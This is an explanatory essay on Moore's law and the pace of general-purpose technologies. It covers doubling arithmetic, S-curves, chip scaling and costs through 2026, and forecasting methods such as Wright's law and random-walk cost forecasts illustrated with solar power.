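# Moore's law, product generations, and why people misjudge the pace of general-purpose technologies

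## Two pictures of technological change

People commonly picture technological change in one of two ways. In one, a technology arrives as a series of products, and buyers compare each product with the one before. In the other, a technology is a measurable quantity that grows or shrinks by a roughly constant percentage every year, sometimes for decades, regardless of which products are on sale. The best-known example of the second is Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubles at a regular interval.

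Smartphones fit the first picture well. Apple has released a new flagship iPhone every year since 2007. In *The iPhones 18 Pro*, a review on his site Daring Fireball, Gruber (2026) listed all twenty with a short note on what each one added, such as a sharper screen in 2010, a fingerprint reader in 2013 and a second camera in 2016. He left the note blank for seven of them. Each of these phones is a *product generation*, a named release that its maker sells as the successor of an earlier one. *Product-cycle intuition* is the expectation that a technology moves in separate steps, one per product generation, so that comparing a release with the previous one is enough to judge progress. By that standard, 2026 was a dull year. Jewiss (2026), in *iPhone 18 Pro Review*, called the new phones "iterative upgrades". Gruber's quick tests put the new chip at about 1.2 times the speed of the previous year's,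 which he thought nice but "not game-changing". He also pointed out that such gains compound and that most people keep a phone for several years. Someone who upgrades after four years therefore gets a larger improvement than any single release provided.

The longest record for the second picture is the price of computing. In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), the economist William Nordhaus put more than 250 devices on one scale, from mechanical calculators to the personal computers of 2006. One unit is roughly the computing power of a person who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies two in 80 seconds. Between 1850 and 2006, the inflation-adjusted price of a unit fell by a factor of about seven trillion. Most of the fall came after about 1945, when the amount of computing a dollar bought began to double every year and a half on average. Over those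 six decades the industry moved from vacuum tubes to transistors to microprocessors, so no single product explains the trend. The pace also varied. Nordhaus's estimates imply a doubling roughly every three years between 1975 and 1985, and in under a year over the next decade.

### The arithmetic of doubling

A quantity follows an *exponential trend* when it grows by a constant percentage per unit of time. The formula is

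N(t) = N0 × 2^(t/T)

where N0 is the starting amount, t is the time elapsed and T is the *doubling time*, the time the quantity takes to double. When t equals T the exponent is 1 and the amount has doubled. When t is three times T, the amount is eight times what it was.

To convert a doubling time into yearly growth, measure T in years and set t to one year:

yearly growth = 2^(1/T) − 1

A doubling time of two years gives 2^(1/2) = 1.41, or growth of 41% a year. It is less than 50% because the second year's growth also applies to what the first year added. Going the other way, T = ln 2 / ln(1 + g), where g is the yearly growth written as a fraction. Gruber's 20% a year works out to a doubling time of 3.8 years, and ten such gains in a row would make a chip 6.2 times as fast. (A rough shortcut is to divide 70 by the percentage, which gives 3.5 years here and gets less accurate as growth gets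 faster.)

Economists often state growth rates as logarithms, so published figures can't always be compared directly. Nordhaus's figure for the years since 1945 is 45% a year, but that is a natural-logarithm rate; in ordinary terms, a dollar bought about 57% more computing each year. *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) extended his work to 2022 using base-10 logarithms. Its figure for ordinary processors in 2000–2005 is 19.5% a year, which is the same pace as Nordhaus's 45%.

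Doubling times make the two studies comparable and show that T can change. In Coyle and Hampton's data, the computing that a dollar buys on an ordinary processor doubled every 1.5 years in 2000–2005, every 3.4 years in the following decade and only about every 21 years in 2015–2022. The last figure averages four benchmarks, one of which became more expensive to run; without that benchmark, the figure is nearer eight years. Progress slowed much less for graphics processors, which many AI developers rely on, from a doubling every 2.1 years before 2015 to one every 3.7 years after.

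### One set of numbers, two charts

Suppose a quantity goes from 1 to 2 in a year. One person concludes that it grows by one each year, and another that it doubles each year. Both conclusions fit the data so far.

| Year | Adding 1 each year | Doubling each year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 8 |
| 5 | 6 | 32 |
| 10 | 11 | 1,024 |

After two years the forecasts are 3 and 4, a difference small enough to attribute to measurement error, but after ten years the larger forecast is 93 times the smaller.

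On an ordinary chart, where equal distances mean equal amounts, the adding forecast is a straight line. The doubling forecast stays almost flat for about six years and then rises steeply, gaining half of its total height in the final year. Its growth rate never changes, even though the curve seems to bend around year eight. The position of the bend depends on where the chart ends. If the chart stopped at year five, the same bend would appear around year three.

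A *logarithmic scale* removes the illusion. Equal distances on it represent equal multiples, so the step from 1 to 2 is as tall as the step from 512 to 1,024. The doubling forecast becomes a straight line, and a steeper line means a shorter doubling time. The adding forecast becomes a curve that flattens, because its last step, from 10 to 11, is about a seventh as tall as its first. But a logarithmic chart also makes large errors look small. A forecast for year ten that was twice the actual value would miss by a tenth of the chart's height.

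Real data can fit both pictures at once. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, calculated how much performance the average dollar spent on AI chips bought in each quarter from 2023 to 2025. An exponential trend fitted to the twelve quarters grows 49% a year, doubling every 1.7 years. But actual growth was about 6% a year until mid-2024, then jumped to roughly a doubling per year as buyers moved to Blackwell, a new generation of chips from Nvidia. An observer could have reported that progress had stalled in the spring of 2024 and that it was extremely fast in 2025. The 49% estimate is uncertain (Epoch AI's 90% range is 36% to 66%) because three years is less than two doubling times.

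### Growth with a ceiling

Many quantities that start out on an exponential trend eventually run out of room. An *S-curve* is growth that starts nearly exponential, passes a point of fastest increase and levels off at a ceiling. The spread of smartphones is one of the examples in *Electricity in international comparison* (2025): the number of owners can grow explosively for a while, but there are only so many people to sell to. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, set out the most common version, the logistic curve:

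dy/dt = k × y × (1 − y/L)

Here y is the quantity, k is its initial growth rate and L is the ceiling. While y is tiny compared with L, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is nearly exponential. As y approaches L, the bracket shrinks towards zero and growth stops. y grows fastest halfway to the ceiling, at y = L/2.

If the quantity in the earlier doubling example has a ceiling of 2,000, it is 31.5 after five years, compared with 32 under unlimited doubling. After ten years it is about 677, compared with 1,024. After twenty it is 1,996, compared with more than a million.

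Sandberg and colleagues showed that early data from an S-curve contain a lot of information about the growth rate and very little about the ceiling. They constructed a family of S-curves that are exactly exponential up to half their height, so no number of perfect measurements below that point could distinguish a low ceiling from a high one. Knowing that growth can't go on forever, which is usually true, is therefore little help in predicting when it will stop. Fitting an S-curve by computer doesn't solve the problem. According to *Forecasting* (2020), a review of forecasting methods, the fitted curve tends to flatten as early and as low as the procedure allows. The review recommends favouring the fit with the highest ceiling.

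### General-purpose technologies

Some technologies matter to the economy far more than others. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg (1992), in *General Purpose Technologies*, complained that economic models had no way to tell the arrival of the microprocessor from that of one more electronic gadget. They proposed the idea of a *general-purpose technology*, which has three marks: industries across the economy use it, it keeps improving, and it prompts inventions in the fields that use it. (Economists shorten the term to GPT, which has nothing to do with the name of OpenAI's models.)

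Electricity has all three marks. Electric motors supplied less than 5% of the horsepower in American manufacturing around 1900 and more than 80% by 1930, while electric power became steadily cheaper and motors more efficient. The third mark was the change in factory layout. A steam engine drove its machines through shafts and belts, so owners had to group the machines close to the engine. Once each machine could have its own motor, engineers could arrange the floor around the work, and much of the gain in productivity came from that redesign.

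Computing qualifies too, though its wide use was harder to foresee. Chips perform simple logical steps, and Bresnahan and Trajtenberg observed that engineers can break down the workings of almost any device into such steps. For example, a chain of identical electronic switches can replace the gears in a clock. Few people would once have thought of mixing fuel and air in a car engine as a computing problem. These substitutions often need far more parts than the mechanical version, and they made sense only because the parts became so cheap. The price of a kilobit of memory fell from over four dollars in the early 1970s to under a cent two decades later.

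Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005) acknowledged in *General Purpose Technologies* that the "general-purpose" label is a matter of degree, because most technologies have each of the three defining traits to some extent. They found that in the United States the price of information technology fell at least 100 times faster than the price of electricity had, yet businesses adopted information technology more slowly. One explanation they offer is that rapidly falling prices give buyers a reason to wait.

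### Capability, cost and economic effect

A technology can evidently advance quickly on one measure and slowly on another. People who talk about "progress" tend to conflate three quantities: what a technology can do, what a given amount of that ability costs, and how much the technology has changed the economy.

The cost of computing is easy to confuse with the price of a product. Six Colors' *iPhone 18 Pro Review* (2026) introduced the phone as Apple's most expensive Pro model ever, but computing can still be getting cheaper, because a buyer pays for much besides computation. Nordhaus cites a Dell computer that sold for $809 in late 2005 and contained a $218 processor; the rest of the price covered drives, ports, software, assembly and the box. Even a chip alone can become more expensive while computing gets cheaper. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times what its P100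 cost in 2016, after inflation, and delivers roughly 200 times the performance.

Capability also includes more than speed. Nordhaus's index leaves out reliability, size, portability and the ability to connect to other machines, so it understates some of what computers gained. But a trillionfold rise in calculations per second does not imply a trillionfold rise in usefulness.

The link between computing's cost and its economic effect is even weaker. Nordhaus argued that cheaper computing helps the economy roughly in proportion to computing's share of all capital, meaning the buildings, machines and equipment that businesses use. Computers, software and office equipment were 0.1% of American capital in 1945 and 2.3% in 2000, so the same yearly improvement would have contributed about a twentieth as much in 1945. Productivity growth has slowed in many countries since the mid-2000s, but Coyle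 and Hampton found that computing kept getting cheaper quickly for at least the first decade of that slowdown. They concluded that a shortage of computing power had not held productivity back, and put more weight on skills and on how firms organise their work.

Each picture can lead people to expect too little or too much, whether of chips, AI or quantum computers. Product-cycle intuition most obviously leads them to expect too little, because a 20% gain over last year's model looks trivial. It can also lead them to expect too much if they take one exceptional generation for the normal pace. Someone who extrapolated the exponential trend of 2000–2005 for ordinary processors to 2022 would have expected a dollar to buy about 200 times more computing than it did, going by Coyle and Hampton's averages. A forecaster extrapolating in 1940 from the record of mechanical calculators would have seen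 perhaps a tenfold gain over a skilled clerk and missed nearly everything that followed.

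## What Moore's law measured and how the industry kept it going

Moore's law began as a forecast about manufacturing cost. In 1965 the magazine *Electronics* asked Gordon Moore, head of research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, to look ten years ahead. Engineers had only recently learned to make integrated circuits, which hold many electronic components on one piece of silicon. Moore argued in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965) that these chips would spread because they made each component cheaper, and he estimated how many components it would be economical to put on each chip.

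### The cheapest chip

For a simple circuit, the silicon and its package cost nearly the same however many components they hold, so doubling the number of components almost halves the cost of each. Larger circuits are more likely to contain a defect, which can ruin the whole chip, and past a certain size the cost of the ruined chips outweighs the saving. So at any given time, one number of components per chip gives the lowest cost per component. On Moore's curves, that number was about 10 in 1962 and 50 in 1965. He expected it to reach 1,000 by 1970, with each component costing a tenth as much as in 1965.

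Defects were a smaller problem than a simple calculation suggests. If each transistor has a 90% chance of working, independently of the others, a chip that needs eight good ones should work only 43% of the time. IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law* explains that flaws land on the silicon at random, and one flaw can destroy two neighbouring transistors at once. A small group of transistors packed close together is therefore about as likely to survive as a single one.

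The long-range forecast rested on five data points, starting with a single transistor in 1959. On a logarithmic scale they lay close to a straight line, with the number of components doubling every year. Sixteen doublings, one for each year from 1959 to 1975, turn one component into 65,536, and Moore forecast that the cheapest chip of 1975 would hold 65,000. He also checked that they would fit: manufacturers could already place transistors two thousandths of an inch apart, or 250,000 to the square inch, so 65,000 needed about a quarter of a square inch. *Moore on Moore*, an essay that draws on his later recollections, quotes him calling the forecast "a lucky guess". The year before he made it, he had heard a Westinghouse engineer predict 250,000 logic gates on a single wafer by 1974, and had thought the idea ridiculous.

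### From one year to two

By 1975 Moore had co-founded Intel, and in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (Moore, 1975) he split the roughly 65,000-fold increase in components per chip since 1959 into three factors. The largest chips had become about 20 times bigger, and finer lines had packed components about 32 times more densely. Together those explain a 640-fold increase. He attributed the remaining factor of about 100 to "circuit and device cleverness", mostly ways of wasting less space between components.

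Cleverness had contributed more than either bigger chips or finer lines, but it was nearly used up. The newest memory design left so little empty space that Moore expected cleverness to add at most another factor of four. He saw no reason for the other two trends to slow, and he suggested that the component count might double every two years by the end of the decade. This was slightly cautious, since bigger chips and finer lines at their past rates would have doubled the count every 1.7 years. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, Moore also revised his forecast because his newer data included more microprocessors, which were less dense than memory chips.

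Many people quote a doubling time of 18 months, which Moore said he never proposed. He attributed it to an Intel colleague, Dave House, who combined the two-year doubling with the rising speed of transistors to get a figure for computer performance. Flamm (2021), in *Measuring Moore's Law*, found the same doubling time in memory chips, where a new generation arrived about every three years and stored four times as many bits as the last.

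### Tuomi's objection

Moore's law has so many versions that a defender can usually find one that fits. In *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* (2002), Ilkka Tuomi argued that the law had never been valid and that people had restated it to match the data. Moore's 1965 forecast was about the cheapest chip, but in 1975 he plotted the most complex one. Later writers applied the law to processing power instead of the number of components, and then to the price of computing. The choice of doubling time matters even more. Over 40 years, doubling every year gives about 100 million times as much growth as doubling every three years.

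Tuomi also examined Moore's 1975 evidence, which used the example of a memory chip with 16,384 bits. Moore's chart shows the chip with about 32,000 components, but his arithmetic assumes about 64,000. Intel sold it for only a few months, so it was probably not the cheapest design. An analyst could also date a 16-kilobit memory chip to 1976 by first availability or to around 1983 by volume shipped. If component counts double every two years, they grow by a factor of 11 over that gap.

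The criticism of the 1965 forecast is fair, though the miss was one or two doublings out of sixteen. Against the two-year version, Tuomi's case is weaker, and his own numbers are the best reply to it. Intel's first microprocessor had 2,250 transistors in 1971 and its Pentium 4 had 42 million in 2000. That is an average doubling time of 2.04 years. (Doubling every 18 months would have produced about 1.5 billion.)

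His data are stronger evidence against regular doubling. The transistor count on Intel's processors doubled about every 22 months in the first decade, every 33 months after the 80386 chip, and every 54 months across the Pentium, Pentium Pro and Pentium II. It then jumped when Intel moved memory onto the processor chip. According to *Moore on Moore*, Moore checked his predictions in 1995 and found that they had not worked out exactly, but that the industry had kept fairly close to the pace. The two-year law described the long-run average well but didn't reliably predict the transistor count of the next processor.

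### How separate generations made a smooth line

Chip makers advance in steps, from one manufacturing process to the next. Each process is a product generation with its own equipment and materials, and the industry calls it a "node". In the usual step, as Flamm describes it, the smallest feature that a factory can print shrinks by 30%. Since 0.7 × 0.7 is 0.49, a transistor then takes up half the area and twice as many fit on the same silicon. The effect on cost follows from an identity:

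cost per transistor = (processing cost per area of working silicon) × (area per transistor)

For decades the first term rose only slowly, because manufacturers periodically moved to larger wafers, the discs of silicon on which they make many chips at once. If that term is flat, halving a transistor's area halves its cost. A new process every three years then cuts the cost by 21% a year, and one every two years by 29%.

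Intel published its own version of this calculation in 2015. Flamm reads these values off its chart, with the 2002 process set to 1:

| First shipped | Process | Cost per area | Area per transistor | Cost per transistor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 130 nm | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2004 | 90 nm | 1.09 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| 2006 | 65 nm | 1.24 | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| 2008 | 45 nm | 1.43 | 0.24 | 0.34 |
| 2010 | 32 nm | 1.64 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
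| 2012 | 22 nm | 1.93 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| 2014 | 14 nm | 2.49 | 0.04 | 0.11 |

Area shrank by less than half at most steps because the wiring between transistors became more complicated, but it shrank faster than processing costs rose. Flamm suspects that an identical 38% reduction five times in a row is Intel's trend estimate rather than an average of real chips.

Each generation follows its own S-curve. Engineers demonstrate a chip, the leading manufacturer ships samples two or three years later, and volume production follows. Costs reach their lowest point only after factories have refined the process and competitors have arrived, and by then there is little left to gain. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC is already planning for this stage of its current 2-nanometre process. TSMC (2026) expects N2U, a version due in 2028, to fit only 2–3% more logic into the same area than the earlier N2P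 version. On a logarithmic chart covering decades, the steps between generations almost disappear as long as each new S-curve starts climbing before the previous one flattens.

Getting the next curve to start on time takes coordination. Lithography machines (which print the circuit patterns), materials and design software come from different companies, and a factory can't use one without the others. In the early 1990s SEMATECH, an American research consortium, sponsored a shared roadmap to introduce new processes sooner. The roadmap grew into the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors. The interval between new processes fell from three years to two in the mid-1990s and stayed there until 2014. Flamm gives the roadmap much of the credit. *Moore on Moore* calls the law partly a self-fulfilling prophecy, since suppliers and customers knew from the published pace what to prepare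 for.

Tuomi rejects this. In his view the law drove nothing, and chips improved quickly because of unusual economic conditions, in which supply ran ahead of demand and the industry largely generated its own growth. The change of pace in the 1990s is evidence against his view, although Intel also had its own reason for it. The company had fallen as much as three years behind the memory makers and adopted a new process every two years to catch up.

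But a timetable could not guarantee the result. In 2005 Intel expected 450-millimetre wafers to arrive with its 22-nanometre process and bring processing costs back down, but they never arrived. After 2014, Intel waited nearly five years for its next process. The forecast helped make itself come true as long as engineers could meet the dates at an acceptable cost.

### Why clock speeds stopped rising

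Until about 2004, smaller transistors also ran faster at no extra cost. Moore had noticed in 1965 that a shrunken circuit could run at higher speed for the same power per unit area. In 1974 Robert Dennard, an engineer at IBM, and his colleagues turned this into a rule, now called *Dennard scaling*. A switching transistor uses power in proportion to

C × V² × f

where C is its capacitance (roughly, how much charge it takes to switch), V is the voltage and f is the clock frequency. If every dimension and the voltage shrink to 0.7 of their old values, C falls to 0.7 and V² to 0.49, while f can rise by about 40%. Power per transistor comes out at 0.49. Since the transistor also occupies 0.49 of its old area, the chip runs 40% faster without getting any hotter.

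The voltage could not keep falling. A transistor needs a minimum voltage to switch on, its threshold voltage, and some current leaks through even when it is off. Neither shrinks in proportion to the transistor, and *Real-Time Analysis of Unstructured Data with Machine Learning on Heterogeneous Architectures* (2025) identifies them as the factors that Dennard scaling did not account for. With V fixed, the same calculation gives each transistor the same power in half the area, so each generation would double the heat per square millimetre. This limited processors to around 4 GHz, and in 2004 Intel cancelled two planned chips, Tejas and Jayhawk.

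Transistors kept shrinking, and manufacturers used the extra ones to put several processors, or *cores*, on each chip. More cores help only if software can divide its work among them. Amdahl's law gives the limit:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/n)

Here p is the share of the work that a program can divide among cores, and n is the number of cores. A program that can divide 90% of its work runs 4.7 times as fast on eight cores as on one, and at most ten times as fast however many cores it uses.

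Flamm measured the effect on Intel's desktop processors with standard test programs. On integer tests, which cover everyday jobs such as processing code and compressing video, performance grew 58% a year from 1995 to 2000, 33% a year from 2000 to 2004 and 17% a year from 2005 to 2016. The doubling time rose from 1.5 years to 4.4, while a new manufacturing process still usually arrived every two years. Someone who thought Moore's law was about speed would have dated its end about a decade earlier than someone who counted transistors.

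### What the trend cost

The cost of keeping up with Moore's law also rose exponentially. *Rock's law*, named after the early Intel investor Arthur Rock, is the observation that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years, which is a factor of 32 over two decades. Lithography machines account for part of the increase. The consultancy Simon-Kucher puts a current extreme-ultraviolet machine at about $220 million and its successor, High-NA, at about $380 million. The firm counts a dozen manufacturers at the leading edge in 2000, six in 2010 and three in 2026.

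Designing a chip became more expensive too. Flamm cites an estimate that an advanced design cost under $30 million in 2004 and $270 million in 2014. A company that sells many millions of chips can spread that cost across them, but a smaller one may do better on an older process.

Research effort grew along with costs. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) treated growth as the effective number of researchers multiplied by the productivity of each. They estimated the number of researchers by dividing companies' research spending by the wage of highly skilled workers, rather than by counting people. By that measure, doubling chip density takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Density kept growing at about the same percentage rate, so each researcher contributed about an eighteenth as much to that growth. The industry had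 to double its research effort roughly once a decade to maintain the rate.

Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects to the word "harder". After 25 doublings, a chip is about 32 million times as dense as at the start, and the next doubling adds another 32 million times the original density. *Must-Read* questions why that should take only as many people as the first doubling. This is a fair criticism of the baseline, because a researcher who adds a fixed amount of density each year will always look less productive in percentage terms. It doesn't change the number of researchers, however, and anyone who extrapolated the trend was also relying on companies to keep increasing their research budgets.

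### Chips in 2026

In September 2022 Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, said Moore's law was dead. The same month Pat Gelsinger, then head of Intel, said it was "alive and well". Four years later, whether the law holds still depends on what people count.

Transistor density is still rising, but slowly. Process names are a poor guide to it, since the transistor gates in a "5-nanometre" process are spaced nearly ten times that far apart. *Moore's Law, past and future* calculates density from the smallest area a transistor could occupy, and finds that it doubled every 2.2 years from 1994 to 2002. TSMC promises that A14, due in 2028, will have 1.23 times the logic density of its 2-nanometre predecessor, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* (2026). Even if TSMC achieved that increase every two years, density would take nearly seven years to double.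 A13, due in 2029, is expected to save a further 6% of area.

None of TSMC's announced processes through 2029 uses High-NA machines, which one of its executives called "very, very expensive". But engineers still have ideas, such as stacking transistors on top of one another, which the Belgian research institute Imec expects to do at the 0.7-nanometre generation (Shilov, 2026, *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038, CFET transistors become viable*).

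Most statements of the law refer to transistors per chip, and by that measure ordinary processors are behind schedule. In *What's next for computing?*, Koomey (2026) charted transistors per chip from 1975 to 2025, using a new database that his firm built with colleagues at MIT. He concluded that Moore's law is "definitely slowing" relative to a doubling every two years. Manufacturers can get around this by joining several chips in one package. TSMC now makes packages with 5.5 times the area that a lithography machine can expose at once. It plans to reach 14 times in 2028, a 2.5-fold increase in two years, which would fit about ten large processors and 20 stacks of memory. Transistor counts per package could therefore appear to keep up with the law, but most of the gain comes from using more silicon, which the customer has to pay for.

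The trend has broken for cost per transistor, the part closest to Moore's original argument. Intel's *Press Kit* still defines the law as a doubling every two years "with minimal rise in cost". Tom's Hardware's *Chips aren't getting cheaper to make* reports that Milind Shah of Google found that the cost of a transistor stopped falling with the 28-nanometre process of 2012. Intel's published figures show a decline until 2014, so the date is disputable, but customers acted as though Shah was right. Nvidia and AMD skipped the next process and stayed on 28 nanometres for five years.

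Recent prices point the same way. HWCooling's *TSMC's 1.6nm chips will be unprecedentedly expensive* relays press estimates of about $30,000 for a 2-nanometre wafer, compared with $18,000–20,000 at 3 nanometres. At those prices a wafer would need to hold at least 50% more working transistors just to keep the price of each one level, more than twice the gain TSMC promises for A14. (These are prices, so they include TSMC's profit.)

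Performance growth has held up best, at least on the chips that run AI. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) covers Nvidia's data-centre graphics processors from the mid-2000s to 2025. Performance doubled every 1.43 years for 16-bit arithmetic, which AI developers use heavily, and every 1.67 years for 32-bit. Prices doubled about every five years, so 16-bit performance per dollar doubled roughly every two years.

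Much of the improvement came from circuits that Nvidia designed for AI calculations. The 64-bit arithmetic that many scientists need received less attention, and its performance took between 2.05 and 3.79 years to double. The speed of data transfer between the processor and its memory took more than three years to double, so programs limited by that speed gained much less than the headline rate. Del Sozzo and colleagues also warn against "Huang's law", a popular claim of even faster progress. The claim compares 16-bit results on older chips with 4-bit results on newer ones, which nearly doubles the apparent rate, and designers can't keep reducing the number of bits.

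Energy may set the next limit. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026) traces the energy for one operation from about 100 joules in the 1940s to around a trillionth of a joule in accelerators such as Nvidia's P100, with efficiency doubling every 1.57 years. It puts the floor for conventional silicon at about a tenth of a trillionth of a joule. At the historical pace, the industry would reach that floor about five years after the P100's release in 2016.

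## How well trend lines predict technology

Computer chips are an extreme case of something fairly common. Many products have become cheaper by a roughly steady percentage each year, though usually a much smaller one. These averages come from cost records that Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, used to test forecasts:

| Technology | Yearly fall in cost | Time for cost to halve |
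|---|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | 57% | 10 months |
| Transistors | 39% | 1.4 years |
| Solar modules | 10% | 7 years |
| Beer (Japan) | 3% | 23 years |
| Milk (US) | 2% | 35 years |

### Two forecasting rules

The simplest way to extend such a record is a generalised Moore's law, in which cost falls exponentially with time:

C(t) = C0 × e^(−rt)

Here C0 is the cost today, t is the number of years ahead and r is the rate of decline.

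*Wright's law* ties cost to production instead. It is the observation that unit cost falls by a constant percentage with each doubling of cumulative production, meaning all the units that manufacturers have ever made. Theodore Wright proposed it for aeroplanes in 1936. As a formula,

C(x) = C1 × x^(−w)

where x is cumulative production, C1 is the cost of the first unit and w sets the speed of improvement. Each doubling of x multiplies the cost by 2^(−w). If w is 0.32, that is 0.8, so every doubling takes 20% off the cost.

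The two rules suggest different causes. Under Moore's law, costs fall as the years pass, whatever anyone does. Under Wright's law, they fall as factories gain experience, so a government could speed up the decline by paying for early production. But the data rarely show which is right. Suppose cumulative production grows exponentially, so that x(t) = x0 × e^(gt). Putting this into Wright's law gives

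C(t) = C1 × x0^(−w) × e^(−wgt)

which is Moore's law with r = wg. Solar power is an example. According to Way, Ives and colleagues (2022), in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, the energy it supplied grew by 44% a year for three decades, while its cost fell by about 10% a year. At that pace production doubles every 1.9 years, so a forecaster could equally well describe the cost as falling 10% a year or 18% per doubling.

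Wright's law and Moore's law give different forecasts once production stops growing exponentially. If solar manufacturers had followed their exponential growth trend exactly and then held yearly output constant, cumulative production would take 3.3 years to double, then 6.5, then 13. Over those 23 years, costs would fall 45% according to Wright's law and 91% according to Moore's law.

### Tests on past data

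*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) compares six forecasting rules on 62 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware and energy, with records of 10 to 39 years. It tests the rules by *hindcasting*, which means choosing a past year, fitting each rule only to the data before that year, forecasting the later years and measuring the error. It repeats this for many combinations of starting year and target year.

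Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. The algebra above probably explains why they were so close, since cumulative production grew roughly exponentially in almost every case. A rule based only on each year's production, and therefore on economies of scale alone, did worse over short periods. Nordhaus had proposed a rule that combined Moore's law with Wright's. It fitted past data well but predicted so badly that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the comparison. When time and production rise together, a formula that includes both can't reliably separate their effects.

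Wright's narrow win overstates its practical advantage. The test based its forecasts on the production levels manufacturers actually reached, which a real forecaster would also have to predict. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) again found only a slight advantage for Wright's law. It also found that the two rules usually miss in the same direction and by a similar amount, so their agreement adds little confidence in a forecast. In the data of Nagy and colleagues, forecast errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between rules.

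Progress is much less smooth than a trend line, so one might expect information about individual products to help predict it. In *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026) studied 1.74 million catalogue records for electronic components. They looked closely at 29 measures of performance, such as the clock speed of memory chips, and counted an advance as substantial if the best products improved by more than about 26% between observations. They found that 78% of the bursts of substantial advance lasted a single year.

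They then tried to predict the next advance for 204 such measures. Forecasts that also used the mix of products on sale and the competition between manufacturers were no better than forecasts based only on the history of the best performance. The catalogues don't include sales figures or how much buyers valued each improvement, so better data might still improve the forecasts.

### How far off a forecast is likely to be

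A forecast of future cost is much more useful with a probability range attached. Farmer and Lafond derived one by treating the logarithm of cost as a *random walk with drift*:

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

Here y is the natural logarithm of cost. The drift, μ, is the average yearly change in y and is negative when costs are falling. The last term, n(t), is a random shock with standard deviation K.

Modeling cost as a random walk differs from fitting a straight line to the data on a logarithmic scale. With a fitted line, a bad year is a temporary departure, and the cost should return to the line. A random walk has no such line, so if expensive materials push up the price of solar panels, as they did in the 2000s, the next forecast starts from the higher price.

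To forecast τ years ahead, the method adds τ times the average yearly change to today's value of y. If that average comes from m yearly changes, the standard deviation of the error is

K × √(τ + τ²/m)

The τ inside the root comes from shocks that accumulate after the forecast. The τ²/m comes from not knowing the true drift, and a longer record reduces it. For a 17-year forecast with K = 0.15, the formula gives 1.30 if the record covers five yearly changes and 0.76 if it covers 33. Even an endless record would leave an error of 0.62. (These figures treat K as known. Estimating it from a short record adds more uncertainty.)

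Farmer and Lafond tested the formula with more than 6,000 hindcasts on 53 technologies, each using only six years of data to predict up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with the horizon as predicted, but the average squared error was about twice as large as the formula implied. Shocks tended to persist, so one bad year made another more likely. Farmer and Lafond therefore added a persistence term and set it to 0.63, the value that best matched the errors. Direct estimates from the cost records averaged about 0.25, so the adjusted model was partly fitted to the data it was supposed to predict. Still, that single value matched the errors at nearly all 20 horizons.

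Their own example was the price of solar modules, which stood at $0.82 per watt in 2013. The record gave μ = −0.10, K = 0.15 and m = 33. For 2030, 17 years ahead, the middle forecast in 2013 dollars is

0.82 × e^(−0.10 × 17) = $0.15

With persistence included, the standard deviation of the logarithm of the price is 1.03, a factor of 2.8 in either direction. That gives roughly a two-in-three chance of a price between $0.05 and $0.42, and a 95% range from $0.02 to $1.13. The chance that modules would be no cheaper in 2030 than in 2013 is about 5%, compared with about 1% without the persistence term.

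A range that wide would be of limited use to someone pricing a particular solar farm, but it was enough to support a bet that solar would get cheaper. Many energy modellers were far more cautious.

### Solar power, where experts expected too little

Way and colleagues collected 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of building solar systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. Nine teams had produced them with large models of the economy and energy supply, the kind that inform climate policy. The projected fall averaged 2.6% a year and never reached 6%, but costs actually fell 15% a year. A system that cost $1.00 in 2010 cost about 20 cents in 2020, compared with 77 cents under the average projection and at least 54 cents under the most optimistic one.

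Strictly, these were scenarios of what might happen under given assumptions, not forecasts. Their errors are still informative, because many such models already contained Wright's law. The modellers had added limits to it, such as a floor on the cost of solar and a cap on how fast companies could build it, because many of these models assume that investors can see the future perfectly. Without limits, those investors would build solar implausibly fast to reach the low costs ahead. But real costs repeatedly fell below the floors. A forecast published in 2010 using plain Wright's law came much closer to the actual cost in 2020 than any of these models did.

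Forecasts continued to underestimate solar power. pv magazine describes a review of 40 studies and 150 scenarios in which a few tracked the decline in large-scale solar prices from 2020 to 2022, but none predicted the steep plunge in prices. The magazine also reports that first-quarter forecasts from BloombergNEF, an energy research firm, had averaged about 10% below actual installations since 2011.

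In 2026 forecasters erred in the other direction. BloombergNEF expected 649 gigawatts of new solar capacity as late as August and had cut this to 556 by the end of November, as Øvrebø (2026), in *Kina-brems gir fall i ny solkraft*, reports. The International Energy Agency (IEA) expected 547, compared with 634 in 2025, which would be the first fall in more than a decade. The main cause was a change in China's electricity market that forced solar farms to sell their power at much lower prices. Nothing in the history of panel costs would have revealed that. (Total capacity is still growing. *Interpreting diffusion curves in sociotechnical transitions* (2026) lists confusion between yearly additions and the total stock among the common errors in reading such curves.)

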